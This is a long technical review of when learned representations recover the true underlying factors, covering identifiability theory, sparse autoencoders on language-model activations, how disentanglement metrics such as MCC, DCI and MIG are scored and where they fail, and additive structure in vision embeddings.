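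The 2023 review explains how this extends to nonlinear generators. An environment can be a period of time, a country or a patient in a medical study. The factors must be independent within each environment, so each added environment leaves fewer alternative solutions. The simplest proof needs more environments than factors, and the factors' distributions must differ enough between environments. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) takes the more general view that any extra observed variable, such as a class label, could serve the same purpose as the environment. Sometimes the factors cannot be recovered even up to order and scale. The simplest models recover only the square of each factor, so the sign is lost.

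Time can help in another way, because independent factors in a video are also independent of one another's past values, which again rules out alternatives. For this to work, each factor must depend enough on its own past and be sufficiently non-Gaussian. Paired examples provide similar constraints. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) proves that factors can be recovered from several views of them, such as measurements of one scene by different instruments.

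The remaining option is to limit the generator, but not too strictly. If the generator has to preserve all lengths and angles in every small region, the review shows that it must be linear. Requiring it to preserve only angles allows some nonlinear generators, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two factors can then be recovered up to a rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead places a sparsity condition on which factors influence which observed variables. This approach needs no labels or environments.

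### Learning from differences between texts

Differences between examples can be sparse even when the factors themselves are not. Every object has a position, for instance, but two pictures may show objects in the same position. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pairs of texts, without needing labels for which concepts changed. One pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The second phrase changes the opinion, the colour and the texture, but keeps the shape and the object.

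The method assumes that an activation equals Ac, where c lists the values of the concepts and each column of the matrix A is the direction for one concept. If the two texts have concept values c and c′, subtracting one activation from the other gives

δ = A(c′ − c).

Concepts that stayed the same cancel out in δ. A linear encoder turns δ into a code, and a linear decoder reconstructs δ from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the code at or below a limit β. An ordinary SAE reconstructs single activations rather than differences between them.

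Joshi and colleagues prove that the code recovers the concept changes up to reordering and rescaling. Each column of the decoder is then the direction for one concept. The proof needs the following conditions:

- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than activation dimensions.
- The observed changes are varied enough to span every direction in the space of changing concepts.
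- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, taken together, change all the others.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The code has one entry per changing concept, and β equals the true average number of changes per pair.

Perfect reconstruction alone determines the code up to an invertible linear map. The sparsity limit then rules out maps that mix the factors, because mixing would push the average number of nonzero entries above β.

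With three concepts, the fourth condition can hold even if every pair changes two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. With only two concepts, some pairs must change only the first and others only the second. Concepts may be correlated, but the condition fails if two of them always change together.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using texts with known concepts. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they matched each concept to one entry of the code and averaged the correlations. On a dataset with two correlated concepts, the shift autoencoder scored 0.90. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and a linear probe trained with labels scored 0.77. The advantage was much smaller on most other datasets. For refusals, the shift autoencoder scored 0.62, the best ordinary SAE 0.61 and the probe 0.90.

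These experiments do not quite meet the conditions of the proof. Nobody knows how many concepts change in ordinary text, so the researchers gave the code as many entries as the activation. In a separate test, MCC fell substantially when the code had more entries than there were changing concepts, although steering became more accurate. The researchers also limited the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, which is hard to optimise directly. Finally, when a concept switches, as from English to French, the size of the change may not vary continuously.

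### What ordinary training recovers

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This objective has no term for sparse differences, but it still constrains the representation more than one might expect. In its last step, a language model computes

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the final activation for the text x, and g(y) is a vector that the model has learned for the token y. Suppose a second model, with functions f̃ and g̃, gives every token the same probability after every text. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for a reference token y₀ gives

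f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x) · (g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).

Each token y provides one such linear equation. If the tokens are varied enough for the equations to determine the whole activation, f(x) must be an invertible linear function of f̃(x). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) proved this for a large family of models. Real models have limited data and computing power, so their predictions never match exactly. In the paper's experiments, however, representations came closer to matching up to a linear map as model capacity and the amount of data increased.

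The same formula shows why next-token training can make a factor linearly readable but cannot guarantee it an axis of its own. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix M, and every token vector by the transpose of M's inverse, leaves all the dot products unchanged, and therefore the predictions and the training loss. But if the original model had one coordinate for tense and another for sentiment, each coordinate of the new model may mix the two.

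In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirements that the tokens be varied enough and that the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. The linear match then holds only for the part of each activation that affects the predictions, and the rest can contain anything. They also studied linear patterns within a model. In many language models, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They proved that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern occurs either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. This helps explain why the same patterns recur across models, but not why they arise.

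These results compare models with each other, whereas *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers with the factors behind the data. It assumes that each example's factor values form a point on a sphere, and that the examples of each class scatter around a centre on the sphere in a bell-shaped distribution. It also assumes that an unknown generator maps each point to a different input. If the centres are numerous and spread out enough, a classifier that minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, recovers the factors up to a linear map.

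The labels don't have to name the factors. In one version of the theorem, each training image is its own class, and the classifier must recognise altered copies of it. Reizinger and colleagues also found that networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the known factors of standard disentanglement datasets up to a linear map. The true factors of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are unknown, but linear probes on classifiers trained on it could predict substitutes for them.

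### From linear mixtures to single factors

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would go further and separate the factors. They consider two ways labelled data could arise. In the generative case, the label comes first and influences the factors, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. In the discriminative case, the factors come first and determine the probabilities of the labels, as when a person looks at an image and names what it shows.

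In both cases the label probabilities depend on Wz, where z contains the factors and W is a fixed matrix. The rank of W is the number of independent combinations of factors that matter for the labels. If a network has at least that many units, its best activation is a linear function of the factors, plus a remainder that has no effect on the output. If it has fewer, the best activation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with rank eight, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one when both had two, four or six units. With eight or ten units, the two encoders did equally well.

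In the generative case, Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit will represent exactly one factor if several more conditions hold. The network must have as many units as there are factors, and both factors and activations must be nonnegative. Within each class, the factors must be independent and exponentially distributed. All classes must be equally common and have the same entropy. Finally, among the lowest-loss solutions with a given amount of variation within classes, training must select the one with the smallest average squared activation.

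The last condition separates the factors because mixing them increases the penalty. Suppose a unit computes az₁ + bz₂, where a and b are not negative. The average of its square includes the term 2ab·E[z₁z₂], where E denotes the average. Since the factors are positive, this term increases the penalty unless a or b is zero. If the factors could also be negative, the term might average to zero, and mixing would not increase the penalty.

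In the discriminative case, the labels may depend on fewer combinations of factors than there are factors. The units can then still respond to mixtures of factors, but a sparse decoder applied afterwards can recover single factors if few are active at once and the network gives different sparse combinations different activations. Zhou and Klindt see this as an explanation for why SAEs work on superposed features.

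In their simulations of the generative case, separating the factors was much harder than making them linearly readable. With five factors, every type of encoder they tested became almost perfectly linear. Encoders with non-negative activations separated the factors slowly, and only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. All ten did so with enough weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

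Starting from that better setting, where MCC was 0.99, they broke the conditions one at a time. Making some classes much more unpredictable than others lowered MCC to 0.66, though the linear readability score was still 0.96. Adding a constant for each class to the output layer largely restored MCC. Giving the factors a negative sign 10% of the time lowered MCC to 0.77, and half the time to 0.05. But an encoder allowed to produce negative activations still reached 0.97, so requiring nonnegative activations may matter less in practice than in the proof.

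### How well the assumptions fit real models

The theorems about ordinary training describe the best possible solution, or models whose predictions match exactly. They also concern the final activation, which the output layer multiplies by its token or class vectors. They do not imply linearity in earlier layers, which researchers often study. The 2023 review lists the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open question.

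Language models may not have enough dimensions either. Many choose among tens of thousands of tokens using an activation of a few thousand numbers. If the true next-token probabilities depend on more independent combinations of factors than the activation has dimensions, Zhou and Klindt's result implies that the best activation is generally nonlinear. Nobody knows how many combinations there are. Reizinger and colleagues note that some factors, such as an object's orientation, need a curve rather than a straight line even when there are enough dimensions.

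Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect evidence that real networks separate factors. If two networks both represent the same factors with separate neurons, a neuron that responds to a single concept in one should have a close counterpart in the other. They scored each neuron's selectivity with an automated interpretability measure and compared that score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other network. The two measures rose together in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were only 0.16 and 0.14, which could be due to chance. These results are compatible with the theory but test it only loosely, because a neuron that mixes two factors could also recur in many networks.

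All these theorems also assume that there is one correct set of factors. Zhou and Klindt consider this the largest gap between their theory and reality, at least for sparse factors, and suspect that no amount of data could close it. The problem arises even in the simple electrical circuit from Joshi and colleagues' paper on evaluation. The circuit's resistance depends on temperature, and its voltage equals current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code with all four quantities describes the circuit correctly, and so does one with only temperature and current. Which code is better depends on what the engineer wants to do with it.

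## How the match between features and factors is scored

To check whether a method recovers factors in practice, researchers run it on data with known factors and score how well its code matches them, usually from 0 to 1. The common scores test for different kinds of recovery, so the same code can get nearly 1 on one score and nearly 0 on another. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering factors. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 papers, followed by linear R², used in nine.

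### What each score measures

MCC starts from the correlation between every factor and every feature. An algorithm pairs each factor with a different feature so that the absolute correlations add up to as much as possible, and MCC is their average:

MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, f_π(j))|.

Here d is the number of factors, zⱼ is one factor, and π assigns each factor a different feature. Reordering the features or multiplying one by a nonzero constant doesn't change the MCC, so it tests recovery up to reordering and rescaling. A variant that correlates ranks instead of values also allows a feature to be a curved function of its factor, as long as the function always rises or always falls.

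Some papers apply the best linear map between the two sets of variables before computing MCC. *I Don't Need u* (2021) computes MCC with and without this step to compare training runs of the same model. With the step, MCC tests only whether the variables are recovered up to a linear map, so it matters which version a paper used.

Linear R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the features can predict, averaged over the factors. For one factor z with prediction ẑ,

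R² = 1 − E[(z − ẑ)²] / Var(z).

This tests recovery up to an invertible linear map and, like any linear probe, can't distinguish a code that mixes the factors from one that separates them. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual factors and R² where it guarantees recovery only of a group of factors.

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe learns to predict each of K factors from L features. The entry Rᵢⱼ of an importance matrix records how much feature i contributes to predicting factor j, scaled so that each factor's column adds up to 1. Dividing a feature's row by its total gives Pᵢⱼ, and then

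Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ and Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

Disentanglement Dᵢ is 1 if feature i helps predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness Cⱼ is 1 if the probe uses only one feature to predict factor j, and 0 if it relies equally on every feature. The overall D is an average weighted by each feature's share of the total importance, while the overall C is an unweighted average. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe's predictions.

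*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connected these scores to identifiability. With a linear probe and as many features as factors, the code recovers the standardised factors up to order and sign if all three scores equal 1. With a nonlinear probe and a suitable measure of importance, each feature may instead be any invertible function of its factor.

The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no probe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, defined it as

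MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(f₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(f₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ).

H(zₖ) is the uncertainty about a factor, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing a feature reduces it. The feature f₍₁₎ carries the most information about zₖ, and f₍₂₎ carries the second most. Subtracting the mutual information for f₍₂₎ lowers the score of a rotated code, in which several features carry information about the same factor. MIG measures whether one feature carries more information about each factor than the others do, but not whether that feature also carries information about other factors. Applying an invertible function to a feature does not change the score. Estimating mutual information usually requires sorting values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins and 10,000 examples.

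### Three codes for position and colour

Suppose an object is on the left or the right (p = 0 or 1) and is blue or red (c = 0 or 1), with all four combinations equally common. Consider three codes:

- The mixed code from earlier has h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c.
- The split code has one feature for red objects on the left, one for red objects on the right, and one for any object on the right. Each is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise.
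- The packed code has h₁ = 2p + c and a feature of pure noise.

For the split code, a linear probe predicts colour by adding the two "red" features with equal weight and position from the remaining feature alone. This gives the following importance matrix.

| Feature | Position | Colour | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red on the right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| On the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
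| **Cⱼ** | 1 | 0.37 | |

Each row has a single nonzero entry, so disentanglement is perfect. Completeness is 1 + 2(0.5 · log₃ 0.5) = 0.37 for colour and 1 for position, for an average of 0.68.

The next table gives the scores for all three codes, assuming unlimited data and a linear probe. The measure of importance is the size of each weight on standardised features.

| Code | MCC | Linear R² | D | C | MIG |
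|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Split | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Packed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MCC is nearly the same for the mixed and split codes, though they fail in opposite ways. Disentanglement separates them clearly, but its perfect score for the split code overstates how well that code separates the factors. The feature for red objects on the left never responds to an object on the right, so it carries information about position. The probe did not use that information because another feature gives position exactly.

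The packed code gets a perfect MIG because the four values of h₁ identify all four combinations. This also happens in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a β-VAE that gathered all the factors into one unit when trained on simple data with a large β, and got a high MIG as a result.

The score also depends on the choice of probe. A decision tree can read both factors of the mixed code from h₁ alone, which would raise the code's completeness from 0.02 to 1 without changing the code.

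*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested a rotated code, which scored 0.17 on MIG, 0.40 on both disentanglement and completeness, and 1.00 on informativeness. The same code scored 0.96 on the lenient classifier metric from the original β-VAE paper.

### Failures in controlled tests

Joshi and colleagues constructed codes from formulas instead of training them, so any wrong score was due to the metric. In their electrical circuit example, the code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) should score 1 on every metric. The code (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) also keeps the four quantities separate but transforms them nonlinearly, so only metrics that allow nonlinear functions should give it a perfect score. A code of random numbers should score 0.

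Correlated factors inflate MCC. If a thermostat makes temperature and current rise and fall together, a feature that mixes the two will correlate strongly with both. In the mixed code for position and colour, a correlation of ρ between the factors gives

MCC = ½ [(2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ) + √((1 + ρ)/2)].

This score is 0.80 when ρ is 0, 0.91 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9, although the code is the same. Joshi and colleagues found values up to 0.97 for mixed codes in their experiments. Disentanglement had the opposite fault. It fell almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so a usable code scored no better than a useless one. The correlation did not affect R².

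MCC is still standard for factors that depend on each other. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports it together with the Amari distance, which compares the estimated unmixing matrix with the true one. The Amari distance avoids the problem, but it can't be computed for a pretrained model because the true matrix is unknown.

MCC can also fail to detect lost factors. When the researchers removed factors from a code and kept the rest perfectly separated, MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because they averaged only over the pairs that could be matched. For independent factors, R² fell in proportion to the number lost.

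Their results for disentanglement (D) conflict. They report that D stayed perfect after nine of ten factors were lost, and prove that this happens when the probe gives the lost factors zero importance, but D declines steadily in another of their plots. The scaling of the importance matrix may explain the difference. If a code keeps only position, its one feature has importance 1 for position and 0 for colour, so D is 1. Scaling colour's column to add up to 1, as the definition in *DCI-ES* requires, changes the feature's importances to (1, 1), and D drops to 0.

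A code may omit a factor without harm if the other factors determine it. For example, a code for the circuit may keep only temperature and current. In the experiments, R² and disentanglement detected a factor that depended on one other factor, but no score detected one that depended jointly on two. Such dependence can also lower D for a perfect code. Temperature and resistance predict each other, so a nonlinear probe may use the features for both to predict either one.

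Extra features can make scores misleadingly low or high. When the researchers replaced each factor z with the pair sin z and cos z, MCC was about 0.85, because neither feature alone matches the factor. Spreading each factor over ten features lowered MCC to about 0.65, although no information was lost. For linear mixtures, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every feature still mixed factors.

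### The chance level of MCC

With enough features, some will correlate with a factor by luck. If a feature is unrelated to a factor, their correlation over n examples follows roughly a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. MCC picks the best of m features, and the largest of m draws from such a curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero. The chance level is therefore about

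√(2 ln(m) / n).

The number of factors has little effect on the chance level as long as it is much smaller than m. For a dictionary of 16,384 features tested on 1,007 examples, 2 ln(m) is 19.4 and the chance level is about 0.14. With 100 examples it is about 0.44, so an MCC of 0.5 would be weak evidence of a match.

The formula underestimates the chance level for small samples. With half as many random features as examples, and as many factors as features, Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83, while the formula gave 0.48. They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one feature for every ten examples. That rule suits small codes, but it is too strict for large dictionaries because the chance level depends on m only through its logarithm. For 16,384 features, the rule would require 163,840 examples, which would lower the chance level to 0.01, but about 7,800 examples are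 enough to lower it to 0.05.

SAE features are also inactive most of the time, and one that never activates on the test texts cannot match any factor. This reduces chance matches, but if only 1,000 features are ever active, the chance level with 1,007 examples is still 0.12.

A better remedy is to choose each factor's feature using one set of examples and measure the correlation on another, since chance correlations in the first set do not carry over to the second. An unrelated feature then has an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, or 0.03 for 1,007 examples. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) splits its samples in half to do this. Mueller and colleagues, whose test set has 1,007 sentences, also choose SAE features using training data, so the 0.14 does not apply to their results.

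### Scoring a large dictionary

These scores suit a short, complete list of factors and a code of about the same size. An SAE for a language model has thousands of features, but the experimenter may have labels for only four concepts, in which case MCC scores only four features. Even a matched feature may vary mostly with something unlabelled, which only a score in the reverse direction, from factors to features, would reveal.

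The meaning of a completeness score also depends on the size of the dictionary, because the logarithm in its formula has base L, the number of features. Splitting a factor evenly over two features gives a completeness of 0.37 when there are three features, but 0.93 when there are 16,384. In the larger dictionary, an even split would have to cover about 456 features to score 0.37. Informativeness also tends to rise with size. On images with seven factors, Eastwood and colleagues measured 0.75 for an autoencoder with five units, 0.92 with seven and 1.00 with 100. A study should therefore state the number of features, factors and examples, and compare only codes of similar size.

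The score should also allow several features to match one factor. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for image models. They treat each feature as on or off and find the one that best matches a label such as "striped belly". They then set aside the labelled images that feature covers, look for another feature that matches the rest, and repeat until adding a feature no longer improves the combined match. Larger dictionaries score higher even without training, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

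Some baselines are harder to beat than an untrained SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values, or with decoder directions that had to stay close to their random starting points. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). The last of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because the directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves room for substantial learning. Another kind of baseline randomises the model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights can get interpretability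 scores surprisingly close to those for a trained one.

With artificial activations, the experimenter chooses the true directions and can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

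*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial activations, but it uses "MCC" for the average cosine between matched dictionary directions and true ones, not a correlation between activations and labels. The same formula gives the chance level for this version, with the number of dimensions in place of n. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.4.

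## How far vision models separate known factors

Researchers can show a pretrained vision model pictures with known factors and study the embedding, the activation that the model outputs for a whole picture. One 2026 study tests whether an embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each factor's value. Another study from that year measures how much of the variation in the embeddings comes from the factors.

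### Embeddings as sums

Earlier work looked for such sums in CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one encoder for images and another for text. Its training makes the embedding of an image similar to the embedding of its caption. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied the text embeddings of phrases such as "a red bike" and "a blue house", and asked how close each one is to

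u₀ + u(colour) + u(object),

where u₀ is the average embedding of all the phrases. To find the vector for red, they averaged the embeddings of every phrase containing "red" and subtracted u₀. They proved that this procedure gives the closest possible sum, as judged by squared error. An embedding that equals such a sum has an additive factorisation. This fits the 2018 definition of disentanglement by Higgins and colleagues, because swapping red for blue then changes only the colour part.

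The same paper explains that text embeddings are exact sums only if the model treats the factors as independent of each other for any given image. CLIP's embeddings define a probability for every pairing of a text with an image, and the logarithm of that probability is the dot product of the two embeddings plus a constant. If the text embedding is a sum, the probability is therefore a product with one term for each factor. The factors are not independent in some phrases, such as "green house", where the second word affects the meaning of the first.

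The approximation was good enough to be useful. MIT-States is a set of photographs, each labelled with an adjective and an object. Comparing each photograph with a separate caption for each of 28,175 possible pairs gave the right pair 7.7% of the time. Replacing the captions with sums built from only 360 averaged vectors raised this to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the sums did slightly worse than the captions (10.8% against 12.4%).

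In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah linked disentanglement to the recognition of unfamiliar combinations. They used an image generator to make pictures of adjective-noun pairs, such as a checkered platypus and a straw bathtub, and removed any pair they found in public CLIP training data, which left about 21,000. The CLIP models that recognised these pairs best also tended to score higher on measures of how well they separated the adjective from the object, including DCI. Text embeddings scored higher than image embeddings, and the researchers suggested that training on captions passes the separation from text to images.

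### Why new combinations might require sums

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) gave a theoretical reason for the connection. If k factors can each take n values, there are nᵏ combinations, and no training set contains more than a small fraction of them. They asked what properties embeddings must have for linear probes trained on some combinations to work on all the others.

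The paper sets three requirements. Divisibility means that the probes leave a region of the space for every combination of factor values. Transferability means that probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every factor correctly in all combinations, including those left out of training. Stability means that probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

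The theorem covers k factors with two values each, and probes trained by gradient descent on the usual loss for binary classification. A permitted training set can consist of one starting combination and k others, each of which changes a different factor. The theorem also holds if the permitted sets are all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the total and so guarantees that both values of every factor appear. Under these conditions, every embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each factor's value, and the difference between a factor's two vectors is perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other factor.

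The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, training moves the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the small training sets, only one example has the changed value of a given factor. As the only member of its class, it must lie exactly on the margin.
2. Any combination can play this role in some training set, and stability means that all these sets produce the same probe. Every combination therefore lies on the margin, and the probe's score for a factor does not depend on the others.
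3. The probe's weight vector points along the shortest line from the lone example to the other class. The proof shows that this line must end at the combination that differs only in the factor being classified.
4. Changing a factor therefore always adds the same vector, which makes the embedding a sum. This vector is parallel to the probe's weights. Because changing any other factor leaves the probe's score alone, the change vectors are perpendicular.

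Let position p be 0 for left and 1 for right, and let colour c be 0 for blue and 1 for red. The mixed code h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c shows why an exact sum is not enough by itself.

| Picture | Code |
|---|---|
| Left, blue | (0, 0) |
| Right, blue | (2, 1) |
| Left, red | (1, 1) |
| Right, red | (3, 2) |

Moving the object right always adds (2, 1) and turning it red adds (1, 1), but the two vectors are nearly parallel. If we train a colour probe on every picture except the red object on the left, the widest-margin boundary runs halfway between (2, 1) and (3, 2), where h₁ + h₂ = 4. For the missing picture h₁ + h₂ is only 2, so the probe classifies it as blue. If we leave out the red object on the right instead, the probe classifies all four pictures correctly. If the two vectors were perpendicular, it would not matter which picture we left out.

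Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for factors with two values, and show that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Two dimensions are too few for three two-valued factors, for example, because the factors have eight combinations and the three probes' lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. The minimum does not depend on how many values each factor has.

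Stability is the most demanding requirement. Without it, linear probes can classify every combination perfectly even when the embedding is far from a sum, as several constructed examples in the paper show. Real probes are only approximately stable. The theorem also assumes that the probes are retrained on different data while the encoder stays fixed, whereas in practice developers train the encoder once on a single dataset. It therefore describes what ideal generalisation would require, and researchers have to measure how close real models come.

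### Results for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, Google's related SigLIP models and Meta's DINO models, which learn from images without captions. They used three image datasets that contain every combination of the chosen factor values. PUG-Animal has 39,168 rendered images of animals that vary in species, background, size and texture. A coloured version of dSprites has six factors, and MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, has seven.

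They found the vector for each factor value by averaging, as in the earlier CLIP work. The following values of one embedding entry for four pictures show how this measures separation.

| Picture | Actual value | Sum of factor vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, blue | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Left, red | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Right, red | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The overall average is 3.5. Objects on the left average 1.5, so "left" contributes −2 and "right" contributes +2. In the same way, "blue" contributes −1.5 and "red" +1.5. The sums are not exact, because turning an object red adds 1 on the left but 5 on the right. The squared differences add up to 4, and the squared distances of the actual values from their average add up to 29, so

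R² = 1 − 4/29 = 0.86.

An R² of 1 would mean that each factor has the same effect whatever the other factors are.

The researchers made two adjustments before computing this score. To remove information about anything other than the labelled factors, they trained a linear probe for each factor and kept only the part of each embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by the probes' weights. They also whitened the result, rescaling its principal components to have equal variance, because one large factor could otherwise dominate the score. In an artificial example, an embedding that contained no information about its second factor had an R² of 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 afterwards.

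Pretrained models had R² scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and on each dataset they all beat a CLIP-style network with random weights, which scored 0.12 to 0.42. Averaging can fit some noise, but far too little to explain the random network's score. PUG-Animal has 138 factor vectors and 39,168 pictures, so the expected R² for pure noise would be below 0.004. An untrained network evidently passes on some additive structure from the pixels, and pretraining adds to it. In the pretrained models, about half of the variance in the probes' subspace still depends on particular combinations of factors or on something else. This remaining variance is spread over many directions, and no dominant direction suggests that a factor might be missing.

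Models with higher R² were also more accurate on new combinations. The researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations, and the random network had both the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. The relationship held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most models were close to perfect. It also appeared when CLIP's text encoder supplied the probes, both on PUG-Animal and on a subset of the unusual pairs collected by Abbasi and colleagues.

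This agrees with the theorem but does not show that additive structure causes generalisation, since better models may have more of both. The two measurements also use the same probes. A poorly trained probe lowers accuracy, and it may also lower R² by selecting a subspace that contains more noise.

The evidence that different factors have different directions is stronger. For each pair of factors, the researchers measured the absolute cosine between the vectors for their values, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The average was between 0.09 and 0.12 for pretrained models and 0.32 for the random network. A cosine of 0.1 is an angle of about 84 degrees, so the factors in pretrained models are close to perpendicular. They are not as close as unrelated directions would be, since two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The researchers measured these angles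 in the whole embedding, without projecting onto the probes' subspace.

Vectors for different values of the same factor averaged much higher, between 0.53 and 0.55. Many factors occupied only one or two dimensions. The vectors for the six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a line, while those for orientation formed a curve in a plane. Factors with distinct categories, such as species, occupied more dimensions.

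DINO models had the same structure as CLIP and SigLIP. DINO models learn without captions, so language cannot be the only source of this structure, though language may still contribute to the separation in CLIP.

### Why random networks also allow linear decoding

The studies so far began with linear probes or labels and looked for related structure. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, asked what a successful probe shows about the embedding as a whole. They started from the fact that a linear probe can also recover many factors from a sufficiently wide network with random weights.

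Each unit of a random network computes an arbitrary function ψ of the image. Suppose a factor z equals the average of βψ over the population of functions that random weights could produce, where β is a number assigned to each function. A network with d units samples d of these functions at random. A linear probe can weight each unit by its β divided by d, so that its prediction is a sample average of βψ and its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. Factors that depend on the image in a more complicated way require larger values of β, and therefore more units.

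In a simulation with two factors, a linear probe could decode the factors almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 units. The random network did much worse on a harder task, decoding the position of a small object in a detailed picture. High probe accuracy can therefore mean either that a network has learned the factor or that it computes so many different functions that some weighted sum of them matches the factor.

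Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish the two by reversing the probe. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the embedding, and its accuracy is the forward R². Reverse predictivity is the R² of a linear regression that predicts the embedding f from the factors z:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

Here W and μ are the weights and constants of the best regression. The reverse R² is the share of the embedding's total variance that a linear regression on the factors explains. Suppose 12 entries of a 768-entry embedding exactly encode 12 independent factors, and the other 756 entries have the same variance but are unrelated to the factors. The forward R² is then 1, but the reverse R² is 12/768, or about 0.016.

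Even perfectly represented factors may be unable to reach a reverse R² of 1. A linear function of 12 factors covers at most 12 dimensions, so it can explain no more variance than the 12 largest principal components of the embedding do. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the components from largest to smallest, the ceiling for r factors is

Cᵣ = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where d is the number of dimensions. Dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling makes models with different spectra easier to compare.

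Two further tests measure where the factors are in the embedding and whether their directions are stable across visual styles. Spectral concentration keeps only the r largest principal components, rescales them to equal variance and computes the reverse R² again. A high value means the main directions of the embedding are linear functions of the factors. The transfer test trains a probe on pictures in one visual style and applies it to pictures with the same factors in another style.

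### How much of the embedding the factors take up

For these tests the researchers built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes containing four people and two animals. The same layout appears in two styles, underwater and Wild West, with 10,000 pictures each. The factors are the 12 position coordinates of the people and animals.

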